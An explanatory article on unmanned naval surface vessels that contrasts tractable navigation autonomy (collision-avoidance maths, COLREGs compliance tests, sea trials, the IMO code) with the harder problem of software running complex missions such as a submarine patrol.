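# Unmanned Warships: Why Complex Missions Are Harder to Hand Over Than Navigation, and the Case for Building Trust in Stages

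## Unmanned warships and what navies want to hand over to them

An unmanned ship is a vessel that sails with nobody aboard. People elsewhere may steer it by radio, supervise while software steers, or leave the software to run it alone for hours or days. "Uncrewed" means the same thing, and naval documents usually write USV, for unmanned surface vessel. The smallest are speedboats with cameras and an aerial. The largest that navies have planned are the size of a corvette, a warship one size below a frigate.

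The case for unmanned warships is mostly about money and risk. The Congressional Research Service told the US Congress in *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) that a ship without living quarters can cost less to build, stay at sea longer than a crew could endure, and go where sailors might be killed or captured. The US Navy also wants to spread its missiles and sensors over many more ships, so that losing one removes a smaller part of the fleet, and cheap unmanned ships are one way to do that.

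### Sizes and jobs

The usual labels for unmanned warships, small, medium and large, come from the US Navy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2021), the Navy wanted large vessels of 200 to 300 feet (roughly 60 to 90 metres) and 1,000 to 2,000 tons, and medium ones of 45 to 190 feet and about 500 tons. Small boats can launch from the deck of a crewed warship and extend its reach. Medium and large vessels leave from a pier and do work that might otherwise fall to a crewed ship. Where a vessel starts matters more than its length, because one that leaves from a pier in California has to cross the Pacific on its own.

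The Navy has since loosened this scheme, merging its large and medium programmes in 2025. Its director of surface warfare confirmed in Defense Daily's *Navy Surface Warfare Director Confirms Merging Medium And Large USV* that it had stopped pursuing a mix of large, medium and small vessels. In March 2026 it replaced the merged programme with a "marketplace" in which companies offer medium vessels they have already largely developed. MarineLink's *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program* (2026) reported that one such medium vessel, the Marauder, built by the American company Saronic, is 180 feet long and can carry 150 metric tons. Saronic's small boat, the Corsair, is 24 feet long.

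The job of such a vessel depends on its payload, meaning the sensors, weapons, decoys or cargo it carries. Surveillance is the most established job. The Saildrone Voyager, a small craft that moves mainly by wind, can keep watch continuously for up to 100 days, according to the US Navy's *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025). The same page describes a supply boat that rides half under water so that the Marine Corps can move stores through waters an enemy is watching. Submarine hunting is an old ambition. Sea Hunter, one of the first large American prototypes, began at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA as a vessel for trailing submarines continuously, according to a caption in Defense Daily's *Navy Awards Nearly $1 Billion In Support Work For Family Of USVs*.

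Mine clearance is the job closest to routine use. The Navy's mine-clearance boat was the first unmanned surface vessel it designed for operational service. It tows either a cable and noise-maker that set mines off or a sonar that finds them, while the crewed ship that launched it stays outside the minefield. Carrying missiles is the most ambitious job. A vessel with launchers in standard shipping containers would sail with crewed warships and add to the number of missiles they can call on. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Plans 47 MUSV Drone Ships Through 2031 for Indo-Pacific* adds scouting, screening and deception to the jobs the Navy has in mind for medium vessels.

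These jobs require very different skills from the person or machine in charge. A supply boat has done most of its work when it reaches the right beach, while a vessel trailing a submarine has to keep up with a captain who is trying to evade it.

### Three ways to run a ship with nobody aboard

Under remote control, a person steers the ship and operates its payload over a radio or satellite link. Under supervised operation, the software acts while a person watches and can intervene. Under delegated operation, the software acts within set limits, such as an area, a time period and a list of permitted actions, without a person watching each step.

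"Unmanned" describes whether anyone is aboard a ship, while "autonomous" describes who or what makes its decisions. A boat under remote control is therefore unmanned but has no autonomy. The head of the Royal Navy, General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, distinguished the two in *First Sea Lord Speech at RUSI* when he described his future fleet as "a mix of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous platforms". Even "unmanned" can be imprecise. The Congressional Research Service said in 2021 that the planned large vessels might sometimes carry a few people, and that "optionally or lightly manned" could be the more accurate name.

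One vessel can also operate with different levels of autonomy for different parts of a job. According to the US Navy's *Mine Countermeasures Unmanned Surface Vehicle (MCM USV)* (2025), the mine-clearance boat, when fitted with its mine-destroying payload, finds a suspicious object again autonomously, and then an operator directs the object's destruction. Calling the boat "autonomous" is therefore useful only when the task is specified.

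Navies cannot rely on remote control alone, because an enemy can jam the link or detect the ship's transmissions. Jenkins described Ukrainians upgrading their drones every day to keep ahead of Russian jamming. In a July 2025 notice to industry, which the Congressional Research Service reprinted, the US Navy wanted the control station on land or aboard another vessel, preferably with one station running several ships at once. It also wanted each ship to avoid collisions while keeping radio silence, and to continue its mission safely if it lost contact with the station.

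How much an unmanned warship can do alone depends on which of two kinds of autonomy it has. Navigation autonomy is software that takes a ship from place to place safely and in compliance with the COLREGs. These are the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which specify, for example, which of two ships on crossing courses must give way. Mission autonomy is software that turns an assigned purpose into tasks, carries them out, changes the plan when needed and judges the result. The order "Be at this position by Thursday" requires navigation autonomy. "Find out whether submarines are using this strait, without letting them notice" requires both kinds, because the ship can't complete that order just by reaching a position.

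Engineers already treat navigation and missions as separate pieces of work. When NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-buying command, announced an early contract for a medium vessel, it promised craft capable of "autonomous navigation and mission execution". In slides it presented in 2022, NAVSEA labeled "Mission Autonomy" separately from the interfaces for navigation, payload and control. For its newest small boats, the Navy lists "basic navigation autonomy" first, then software that lets several boats adapt and cooperate.

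The July 2025 notice focuses mainly on navigation. It describes the vessels' purpose as "autonomous carrying capacity" for payloads, and its detailed requests concern hazards, collisions, poor visibility and the recognition of other ships as the COLREGs classify them. It also mentions adjusting radio emissions to the mission, but the mission requirements come from the control station, so people would still decide the ship's purpose while it handles the navigation.

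### The fleets on order

The two navies that publish the most about their plans are both buying unmanned vessels, though on different terms. The US shipbuilding plan of May 2026 was the first to include unmanned vessels in its projections of the future fleet. In it, the Navy requests 63 unmanned platforms and 122 manned ships over five years, as Military Times reported. Defense One's *Drone boats make debut in Navy's 30-year shipbuilding plan* (2026) breaks the 63 down into 47 medium surface vessels and 16 underwater ones. By fiscal year 2031, the Navy wants a fleet of 450, made up of 299 warships, 68 auxiliaries and 83 unmanned vessels.

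In September 2026 the US Navy bought 30 medium unmanned vessels from three companies at an average of $40 million each (Military Times, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*, 2026). Christopher Miller, the acting head of the Navy's robotic programmes, has promised all 30 by the end of 2028 and compared that with the six to eight years it takes to build one destroyer (Defense Daily, *2028 Target for U.S. Navy to Receive 30 MUSVs*). In October, one of the Navy's drone boats deployed for the first time (Seck, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, 2026).

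Unmanned vessels make up a third of the hulls in the plan but far less than a third of the cost. The 47 surface vessels would cost $3.11 billion and the 16 underwater ones $1.1 billion, about $4.2 billion in total. Three new battleships in the same plan would cost $43.5 billion, about ten times as much. Matthew Shortal, a senior official at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, told a congressional commission on the Navy's future that the split between manned and unmanned was reportedly 96 to 4. "We need to start killing manned programs," he said, although he did not name any.

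Britain calls its version the Hybrid Navy. The UK government's *At least six new air defence warships to defend UK waters* lists eight Type 26 and five Type 31 crewed frigates and at least six new crewed warships, which are to control uncrewed vessels from nearby. Around them it places four new kinds of uncrewed craft:

| Type | What it is |
|---|---|
| 91 | Uncrewed missile platform |
| 92 | Uncrewed underwater sensing platform |
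| 93 | Extra-large uncrewed underwater vehicle |
| 94 | Uncrewed sensor platform |

The Defence Investment Plan of June 2026 gives no firm number for Britain's uncrewed fleet, as the UK Defence Journal pointed out. Ministers have committed at least £1.5 billion over four years to start the Hybrid Navy and intend to have a prototype missile platform and the first extra-large underwater vessels in service by 2030, according to parliamentary answers reported by the UK Defence Journal. So far, the Royal Navy has ordered only 20 small boats, for £12.3 million, which it announced in March 2026 in *Navy to buy 20 uncrewed boats as testbeds for future operations* (2026).

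Jenkins insisted that the change "is not about replacing existing capabilities". That is hard to reconcile with the investment plan, which drops a planned generation of crewed destroyers and frigates in favour of the six new ships and their uncrewed companions. He also cited Ukraine, which has destroyed or disabled a third of Russia's Black Sea fleet, largely with maritime drones and long-range strikes. Jennifer Parker, who runs the consultancy Barrier Strategic Advisory, objects that Ukraine's drones achieved sea denial, which means stopping an enemy from using a stretch of water, and that an ocean-going navy has other jobs to do. Her point also applies to autonomy, because an attack boat on a one-way trip to a known harbour has a short, well-defined job, while a Type 92 listening for submarines in the North Atlantic has a long one with no obvious end.

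### A ship that can sail itself

Before placing the September order, the US Navy tested the competing vessels at sea. According to The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*, Miller said they had to run for roughly 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles (about 670 kilometres), an average of about 14 knots, on a single input from a control station. That is an achievement, but it is well short of the range the Navy asked for, which is 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, or 100 hours of running.

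According to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*, the Navy mainly assessed whether a vessel could perceive its surroundings, navigate by itself under the COLREGs and complete a "long-duration mission". "Mission" here seems to mean a long run, as the published criteria include no search, no opponent and no order that might need rethinking halfway. A second round of tests, which the Navy opened in September, relaxes the requirements for speed and refuelling at sea, which also concern the ship itself rather than its tactics. A new Navy centre is still to develop those tactics, along with training and experience in using the vessels.

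The shipbuilding plan justifies counting unmanned vessels by their "level of maturity", but its statement that they "are now projected to be able to perform" the requirements approved by the head of the Navy is a forecast. In *Prototype Warfare*, a November 2026 essay, Josh Richards argues more cautiously that a vessel that completes 2,500 miles has demonstrated engineering, but only repeated work alongside destroyers, supply ships and Marines begins to show how a commander can use it when communications fail.

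Habit may be the main reason navies still don't give a ship that can sail itself a mission and the freedom to decide how to carry it out. Shortal complained that Navy leaders readily agree with him in meetings and then leave the budget unchanged. If that kind of reluctance is the obstacle, more orders and firmer leadership should remove it. Another possible reason is that reaching a place and accomplishing something there are different problems, and success at the first is weak evidence of success at the second. In that case, the Navy could run its 30 vessels for years without a collision and still have no good grounds for trusting a report from one of them that a strait is clear of mines.

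## How a ship navigates by itself

Navigation software runs a ship by repeating a short cycle. It detects nearby vessels, works out how each one is moving, predicts where they are going, applies the COLREGs, chooses a course and speed, and steers. Officers on a ship's bridge do much the same. In the simulator described in *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026), naval trainees pick out the vessel that poses a risk of collision, then fill in a report for the captain on its position and motion, the danger, and their recommended action. Software repeats the cycle far more often than a person could. In *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways*, Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) present a planner for small boats on city canals that makes a new plan ten times a second.

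### From sensors to tracks

An unmanned ship usually has three sources of information about other vessels. Radar measures their distance and direction, even in darkness and fog, but reveals little about what kind of vessels they are. Cameras can show a vessel's type and lights but measure distance poorly. The automatic identification system (AIS), a radio transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed, gives the most detail but is easy to fake. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has adopted rules for a successor to AIS that authenticates its messages. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives January 2028 as the date the rules are expected to take effect. A warship keeping radio silence has to switch off its radar too, which may leave it with only its cameras and whatever other ships choose to broadcast.

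The software then has to decide which radar echo, AIS message and shape in the camera picture belong to the same vessel. A wrong match could assign a tanker's speed to a fishing boat in front of it. The system in *NavEYE* (2026) matches radar with AIS first, since both give positions on a map, then links the result to the camera's detections.

The ship's software keeps a track for each matched vessel, which is a running estimate of its position, course and speed. A common tool for updating tracks is the Kalman filter, which predicts where the vessel should be now, compares that with the latest measurement and calculates an estimate between the two. The more accurate the sensors are assumed to be, the closer the estimate is to the measurement. If the sensors are less accurate than assumed, the estimate can be wrong even though the filter's calculated margin of error is small.

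*Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested this fault in simulations with three to six other boats. For three seconds in each run, the software received measurements that were two seconds old and far noisier than its filter expected. The researchers' own software, trained to learn less from unreliable estimates, reached its goal in 91.4% of runs. A conventional controller, which recalculates the best path at every step, did so in 33.6%. The researchers' software still failed in about one run in twelve, nearly always in a collision.

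### Predicting the closest approach

The simplest prediction is that every vessel will hold its present course and speed. On that assumption, the software can calculate how long it will be until two ships are closest to each other, and how far apart they will be at that moment. Let r be the other ship's position as seen from own ship (the sailor's term for the ship doing the calculation), and let v be own ship's velocity minus the other ship's. Each has an eastward part and a northward part. The formulas that Zhang and colleagues use are then:

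t = (r · v) / |v|²

d = |r − t v|

The dot product r · v is the product of the two eastward parts plus the product of the two northward parts, and |v| is the speed of one ship relative to the other. If t is positive, the closest approach is still to come, and if it is negative, the ships have passed and are drawing apart.

Suppose own ship is heading north at 10 knots, or 10 nautical miles an hour. Another ship lies 4 nautical miles east and 4 north of it, heading west at 12 knots. Then r is (4, 4). Own ship's velocity is (0, 10) and the other's is (−12, 0), so v is (12, 10). Then r · v = 48 + 40 = 88, and |v|² = 144 + 100 = 244. Dividing 88 by 244 gives 0.361 hours, or 21.6 minutes. By then the other ship will be 0.33 nautical miles west and 0.39 north of own ship, a distance of 0.51 nautical miles, or about 950 metres.

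The half-mile figure is only as accurate as the track used to calculate it. If the other ship is really making 10 knots instead of 12, the same formulas give a distance of zero after 24 minutes, so a two-knot error in its estimated speed can make a collision course look like a miss.

One remedy is to predict a range of positions. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (*Staying on Spec*, 2026) used experiments with model boats in waves to calculate the whole region another vessel could reach, then checked the traffic rules against all of it. Straight-line prediction also ignores how other ships respond to own ship's movements. The canal planner therefore predicts both boats' paths together, so it can account for another boat slowing down to let it through.

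### Who gives way, and how

The COLREGs define three kinds of encounter between two ships under power, as *Multiple Ships Cooperative Navigation and Collision Avoidance using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. A ship overtaking another keeps clear of it (Rule 13). Two ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard (right) (Rule 14). When two ships' paths cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way (Rule 15). The give-way ship must make an early, substantial change. The other, called the stand-on ship, keeps its course and speed, which makes it easier to predict.

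In the worked case, the other ship lies 45° to the right of own ship's bow. Dietrich and colleagues' software treats a ship approaching from within 10° of the bow as head-on, and one approaching from 10° to 112.5° on the right as crossing. The other ship is therefore crossing from starboard, so own ship must give way.

The closest-approach formulas also show what each possible response would achieve. The figures below assume that own ship can turn or slow down instantly.

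| Own ship's response | Closest approach (nautical miles) | Time until then (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 0.51 | 21.6 |
| Turn 15° left | 0.07 | 25.2 |
| Turn 30° left | 0.60 | 30.3 |
| Turn 30° right | 1.75 | 16.9 |
| Slow to 5 knots | 2.15 | 24.1 |

A small turn to the left is the worst choice, because it brings the two ships to almost the same place at the same time. A larger left turn takes own ship across the other ship's bow. Turning right or slowing down lets the other ship pass well ahead. If own ship waits 15 minutes before making a 30° turn to the right, the closest approach shrinks from 1.75 miles to 0.88.

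Real planners compare many more options than this. Trevisan and colleagues' planner generates a large number of possible sequences of engine commands, simulates where each would take the boat, and gives each one a penalty S that rises with, for example, a breach of the traffic rules. It then averages the sequences, weighting each in proportion to exp(−(S − S_min)/λ), where S_min is the lowest penalty in the batch and λ controls how strongly the lowest-penalty sequences dominate. The boat carries out only the first step of the result before the planner starts again. Zhang and colleagues' software instead learned to steer by trial and error in simulation, and a separate safety layer adjusts each command only as much as needed to keep the boat clear of others.

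Turning the plan into rudder and engine commands is the most familiar part of the job, since ships have had autopilots for a century. The plan must still be one the ship can physically follow. A large ship takes time to turn, most ships can't move sideways, and wind and waves push them off course. With each new set of sensor readings, the software checks whether the predicted passing distance is growing as it should. If it isn't, the track may have been wrong or the other ship may have turned. The software doesn't need to determine which, because it makes the next plan from the new positions either way.

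### What the rules leave to judgement

The COLREGs were written for experienced officers and leave many quantities open. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) points out that terms such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition. Programmers therefore have to choose the numbers themselves. Dietrich and colleagues count a ship as head-on within 10° of the bow, while Zhang and colleagues use 5°, so a ship approaching from 7° to the right is head-on under the first definition and crossing under the second. The ship running the program should turn right either way, but the other ship should also turn if the encounter is head-on and hold its course if it is crossing. If two unmanned ships use different thresholds, one may be programmed for both ships to turn and the other for only one to turn. *Navigational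 Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) lists translating the COLREGs into algorithms as a continuing challenge.

The steering rules also deal only with pairs of ships, as *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) emphasises. With a third ship present, duties can conflict. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) describe a ship that must hold its course because another is overtaking it, but must also turn to give way to a third that is crossing. It has to break one of the two rules. Rule 2(b) allows for this, recognising that special circumstances may "make a departure from these Rules necessary to avoid immediate danger".

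Rule 2 also holds a ship responsible for neglecting any precaution that ordinary seamen would take, so good seamanship is a legal duty. A good officer slows down before a harbour mouth where ferries tend to appear, and doesn't turn right onto a sandbank just because another ship is to starboard. Programmers can add some of this knowledge piece by piece, but it is much harder to write down everything a careful sailor would think of. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) adds one such piece by dealing with shallow water and other ships in the same calculation.

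Another ship may also fail to give way. If the unmanned ship is the westbound one in the worked case, it is the stand-on ship and should hold its course. If the northbound ship does nothing, Rule 17 permits the unmanned ship to act once the failure is apparent, and requires it to act once the northbound ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. The rule doesn't define either moment in minutes before the closest approach. If the software acts too early, it may turn just as the other ship does, and the two manoeuvres can cancel out. If it waits too long, it runs out of room. Such failures are common enough to matter. The same 2025 review cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor.

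Fishing fleets combine several of these difficulties. A ship under power must keep clear of a vessel engaged in fishing, meaning one whose nets, lines or trawls restrict its movement. A fishing boat heading home with its nets on deck has no such priority. Officers can tell the two apart by the lights or shapes the boat displays and by how it moves. Software has to do so from a camera image, with the gear hidden under water. A cluster of thirty boats also means thirty pairwise encounters at once. An officer would often go round the whole fleet, but a planner that looks only a few minutes ahead could miss that option.

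Small craft may not appear in the AIS data. The international rules on carrying AIS in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) cover passenger ships of any size, ships of 300 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) or more on international voyages, and cargo ships of 500 or more on domestic ones. Most yachts and small fishing boats fall below those limits. A low wooden or fibreglass hull is also a weak radar target, especially among waves, so only the camera may detect it. If the camera misses it too, even software that follows the COLREGs perfectly has no track to apply them to.

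### Testing compliance in simulation

The best recent results come from tests in which the other boats behave reasonably. Trevisan and colleagues ran their planner 780 times on maps of real Amsterdam canals, with two or four boats in each run, and every boat reached its goal without a collision. They then tested two scaled-down boats outdoors in 20 head-on and crossing encounters, with no collisions or rule violations. Both boats used the planner, so neither had to respond to a boat that navigated in an unfamiliar way.

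Zhang and colleagues' results were much less encouraging. They ran 1,600 simulated scenarios with between three and ten other boats, none of which gave way. With its safety layer on, their software reached the goal in 93.6% of runs, falling to 82% when there were ten other boats. Yet it complied with the COLREGs in only 52.3% of the encounters that called for it to give way, so it could evidently avoid collisions while breaking the rules. To count as compliant, a manoeuvre had to be timely and substantial, keep a safe distance, resolve the encounter and leave the boats on the correct sides of each other. The percentages don't carry over to a full-sized ship, because the boats were two metres long and shared a square 32 metres across, which is far more crowded than the open sea. But a full-sized ship running this software would probably also arrive safely more often than it obeyed the rules.

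Müller and colleagues tested compliance more formally. They wrote the give-way rules as logical statements. If an encounter persists for a set time, the ship must turn far enough within a deadline and remove the risk of collision within twice that deadline. They then tested software on two sets of 10,000 two-ship scenarios. In the first set, the other ship moved at random. In the second, an optimisation program had searched for moves that met the other ship's own obligations but would make the software break a rule.

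Software with ordinary training complied in 78.3% of the random encounters and 35.9% of the adversarial ones. Training on adversarial scenarios raised those figures to about 90% and 72 to 73%. The second figure may be too high, because the adversarial test scenarios came from the pool used in training. The adversarially trained versions were also more cautious, and so reached their destination in under 47% of the random runs, compared with 75% for the ordinary version.

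The compliance rate also depends on which scenarios researchers count. The 78.3% covers only scenarios in which a give-way rule applied. When Müller and colleagues included scenarios in which none applied, the same software scored 95.7%. A navy that hears a supplier quote 96% compliance should therefore ask in how many of the test runs a give-way rule applied.

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, had a learning program steer two hostile ships to try to cause a collision. The hostile ships hit the ship being tested in 68 of 100 traffic situations, and when the researchers repeated the training five times, the average was 66.8%. The avoidance system being tested was a simple one that turned right, so these results don't estimate how often a real ship would collide.

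In a follow-up test, the researchers changed the avoidance system to turn left, and the same attackers caused only 19 collisions in 100. After the attackers were retrained against both versions, they caused 55. The count had fallen to 19 because the attackers had never practised against a ship that turned left, not because the ship had become safer. A good score in a stress test can therefore mean that the tester doesn't yet know the system well enough to break it.

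### Trials at sea

Trials of full-sized ships have produced far fewer figures than the simulations. The best-known early trial is Sea Hunter's voyage from San Diego to Hawaii and back in 2019, during a fleet exercise. On the way home it covered 2,000 miles in nine days, an average of about 9 knots, without anyone touching it. The account comes from a 2020 commentary in Defense News by Nevin Carr, a retired rear admiral who was by then a vice president at Leidos, which built the ship. Carr wrote that there were lessons on the way, but he did not say how many times people intervened on the outward leg.

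Many of the problems in Sea Hunter's wider programme involved filters, switches and sensors that nobody had designed to run unattended. The same concern shaped Defiant, a later American prototype with no provision for a crew. Carr had every reason to praise the technology, but he conceded that such vessels were not yet ready for complex roles close to manoeuvring ships. Much of the Pacific is empty, so nine days there is better evidence of endurance than of collision avoidance.

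The builders and the US Navy tried the technology on a much larger ship, the fast catamaran transport USNS Apalachicola. Before delivery, they tested autonomous travel between set points, ship handling, and switching control between the crew and the software. The Navy left darkness, bad weather, encounters with other vessels and compliance with the COLREGs for later tests, so an official's statement that the ship would be able to operate autonomously in a commercial traffic lane was a forecast at the time. The Navy's announcement gives no distances, durations or number of interventions.

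In late 2026, the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai and the American defence company Anduril demonstrated a 368-ton support vessel off Long Beach, California. According to The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*, the trial lasted about three and a half hours, and people monitored it from control stations on shore. The companies reported that it covered autonomous navigation, mission changes, coordination between several vessels and responses to system failures. An HD Hyundai executive concluded that the trial had confirmed the vessel could carry out complex missions. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a single short trial, especially as the published account gives neither the distance covered nor how often the people on shore intervened.

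The US Navy's 2026 tests of medium vessels at least set a distance (360 nautical miles) and a limit on human help (a single input) beforehand. But judging how well a ship avoids collisions also requires knowing how many other vessels it met and how closely it passed them, and none of the three published accounts includes that information.

### The code for merchant ships

Merchant shipping now has an international standard for this technology. In May 2026, IMO adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code), which took effect on 1 July and is voluntary. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which analysed an advanced draft, notes that the code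 applies to autonomous and remotely operated ships even when they have crew aboard. IMO plans to start work in December 2026 on a framework for an experience-building phase. It expects to adopt a binding version of the code by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

The code requires each ship to have an "operational envelope", a description of the area, traffic, weather and technical conditions in which it can operate safely. If the ship leaves that envelope, it must enter a fallback state that its designers have defined and tested in advance. This state must avoid harm to people, other ships and the sea. A human master remains responsible and must have the means to intervene, but need not be aboard. The ship has no privileges over conventional ships, and it must keep records detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct what the software did.

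The code's benchmark is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. It has the applicant agree the evaluation criteria with the national authority and sets no pass mark of its own, such as a maximum number of rule violations per thousand encounters. Two countries could therefore approve the same software on quite different evidence.

National law can also be an obstacle. MarineLink's *The Challenges and Rewards of Pushing Ahead with Autonomous Ships* (2026) reported testimony to the US Congress that American law generally presumes every ship has a crew aboard. Coast Guard officials said they had no authority to waive crewing requirements for autonomous vessels, except in a small pilot programme for recovering rockets at sea. The MASS Code doesn't cover warships, but warships sail the same waters as the ships it does cover, and navies have no comparable public standard of their own.

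### Why navigation is a tractable problem

The failure rates in the simulations are high, and no sea trial has yet shown that a large unmanned ship can handle dense traffic alone. Even so, navigation is the kind of problem that engineers know how to improve. A ship's destination is a pair of coordinates, which stays the same whatever the ship meets on the way. The COLREGs are written down, and where they are vague, programmers can choose a number and publish it for others to challenge. Feedback is constant because each radar sweep shows whether another ship is getting closer or farther away, often with many minutes left to correct a mistake.

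Success is also easy to measure. Anyone with a record of the ships' positions can check whether the ship arrived, how close it came to others and whether it gave way when it should have. Researchers can do this thousands of times in simulation without risking a ship, then use the failures as training material, as Müller and colleagues did.

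## What a complex mission demands beyond navigation

Suppose a navy gives this order to a ship that can already cross an ocean alone: "Patrol this strait for ten days, find and follow any submarine, stay undetected, avoid escalation." Navigation software can bring the ship to the strait and keep it clear of ferries, but someone has to turn the rest of the order into a plan.

### From an order to a plan

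The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) describes a mission as a hierarchy of activities. Broad phases such as the approach, the operation and the return divide into smaller activities, which divide into actions simple enough to carry out directly.

A captain would first ask what the patrol is for. If the fleet needs to know whether submarines use the strait, following the first one out to sea is a mistake, because the next could pass unnoticed. If a convoy is due and the fleet is worried about a particular submarine, following it matters more than the rest of the patrol. The order is worded the same in both cases. Officers call the purpose behind an order the commander's intent, and they rely on it when the wording doesn't settle a question.

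The crew then divides the work. The sonar team tows a line of underwater microphones and only listens, since sending out a sound pulse would reveal the ship. The navigator plans search legs slow enough that the noise of the water doesn't mask the sounds the team is listening for. The engineer sets aside fuel for a chase. The captain adds limits, such as keeping 12 nautical miles off a neighbouring coast and leaving the radar off, and decides which goal takes priority when two conflict.

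On the third night, the sonar team hears something faint that could be a submarine, a whale or a fishing boat's gearbox. The captain changes course to listen from another angle. A day later the contact heads for the neighbour's waters, where following it might cause an incident. Then a foreign patrol boat approaches and radios the ship. Answering would confirm what the ship is, but silence may look hostile. The captain can decide alone or break radio silence to ask the fleet.

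Software that replaces the captain needs the mission's purpose in a form it can calculate with, usually a number for each outcome. It has to run the payload and the ship together, because a ship towing microphones can't speed up or turn sharply without losing much of the sound they pick up. It has to classify the contact, weigh its importance against secrecy and fuel, and rewrite the plan when the contact leaves the strait. It also has to recognise when its orders don't cover a situation and request instructions, even though that means transmitting.

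Some aircraft can already control their own movement but still need a person to manage the mission. The RQ-4D, an unmanned reconnaissance aircraft, lands itself but depends on its pilot to keep track of borders, threats, fuel and the aircraft's own faults, according to a paper written for the US Air Force's Air University.

Avoiding escalation may be the hardest part of the order to program. A writer for CIMSEC, the Center for International Maritime Security, warned that governments may send an unmanned ship closer to an opponent's coast because they think it less provocative when no sailors are at risk. The opponent could take this as preparation for something worse. A 12-mile limit is easy to write into software, but whether a manoeuvre looks like a threat depends on what the opponent believes at the time.

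### How the patrol differs from a voyage

On a voyage, the main conflict is between arriving on time and avoiding collisions, and avoiding collisions takes priority. On the patrol, goals conflict for most of the ten days. Moving closer to the submarine lets the ship track it better but makes the submarine more likely to hear the ship. The goals can also change while the ship is away, for instance if the convoy sails early.

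The patrol also depends on information that someone is deliberately hiding. Sensor errors affect ordinary navigation too, which is why Zhang and colleagues modelled collision avoidance as a problem of partial information. But a ferry's position usually becomes clearer with each radar sweep, whereas another hour of silence from the microphones could mean either an empty strait or a very quiet submarine.

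A ferry's captain wants to avoid a collision with an unmanned ship as much as the ship's owners do, but the captain of a submarine it is hunting wants the patrol to fail, and can study the ship's search pattern and adapt. Hu and Yang (2026), in *Strategic Inference of Adversarial Navigation Objectives for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, calculated how accurately any observer could infer an intruder's hidden destination, such as a port or the landing point of a submarine cable, from its track alone. The limit depends on the current, which pushes the intruder about, so one track can fit several destinations. Their numerical experiments agreed with the calculation.

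The model assumes that the intruder takes roughly the quickest route to its destination, and it treats evasion as random deviation from that route. If a captain deliberately sets off towards the wrong harbour, the deviation isn't random, and the method would predict that harbour with high confidence.

Feedback is also scarce. A submarine could slip past on the second day of a patrol without anyone ever finding out, which makes it hard to correct the error, learn from it, or even judge whether the patrol succeeded.

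There are also few past cases to learn from, because real encounters with submarines are rare and navies keep the recordings secret. Müller's team could generate 10,000 ship encounters because the COLREGs define what counts as a violation. Generating as many realistic submarine hunts would first require a program that behaves like a submarine captain. Software that practises against such a program may learn only how to beat the opponent it trained against, as Sitorus's simulated attackers did.

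### Deciding on partial information

The standard mathematical model for such decisions is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (Kurniawati, 2021) describes its six elements, and the table shows what each one is in the patrol.

| Element | In the patrol |
|---|---|
| States (S) | Every possible situation, including where the submarine is, if there is one |
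| Actions (A) | Turn, slow down, keep listening, send a sonar pulse, ask for orders |
| Observations (O) | Sounds, intercepted radio signals, camera images, messages |
| Transition function (T) | The probability of each next situation, given the present one and the action |
| Observation function (Z) | The probability of each sensor reading, given the situation and the action |
| Reward function (R) | A number for how good or bad each situation or action is |

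The ship never learns the true state. Its software keeps a belief b, which gives a probability to every possible state, and updates it after each action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = k · Z(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum runs over all the states s the ship might have been in, and k is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Solving the POMDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible belief. Such a policy balances gathering information against carrying out the rest of the mission, because information can raise the total reward by improving later decisions.

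Suppose the software starts with a 10% probability that a faint contact is a submarine. Its classifier reports "submarine" for 80% of real submarines and 10% of everything else. One report raises the probability to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. If a second look also produces a report, the probability rises to 88%; if it doesn't, the probability falls from 47% to 16%.

These figures hold only if the errors in the two looks are independent, which is doubtful when the ship listens twice from the same place. The ship therefore also has to choose where to listen from next. In *Information-Theoretic Approach to Navigation for Efficient Detection and Classification of Underwater Objects* (2020), a simulated underwater vehicle chose where to take its next sonar view of a mine-like object, planning up to ten steps ahead.

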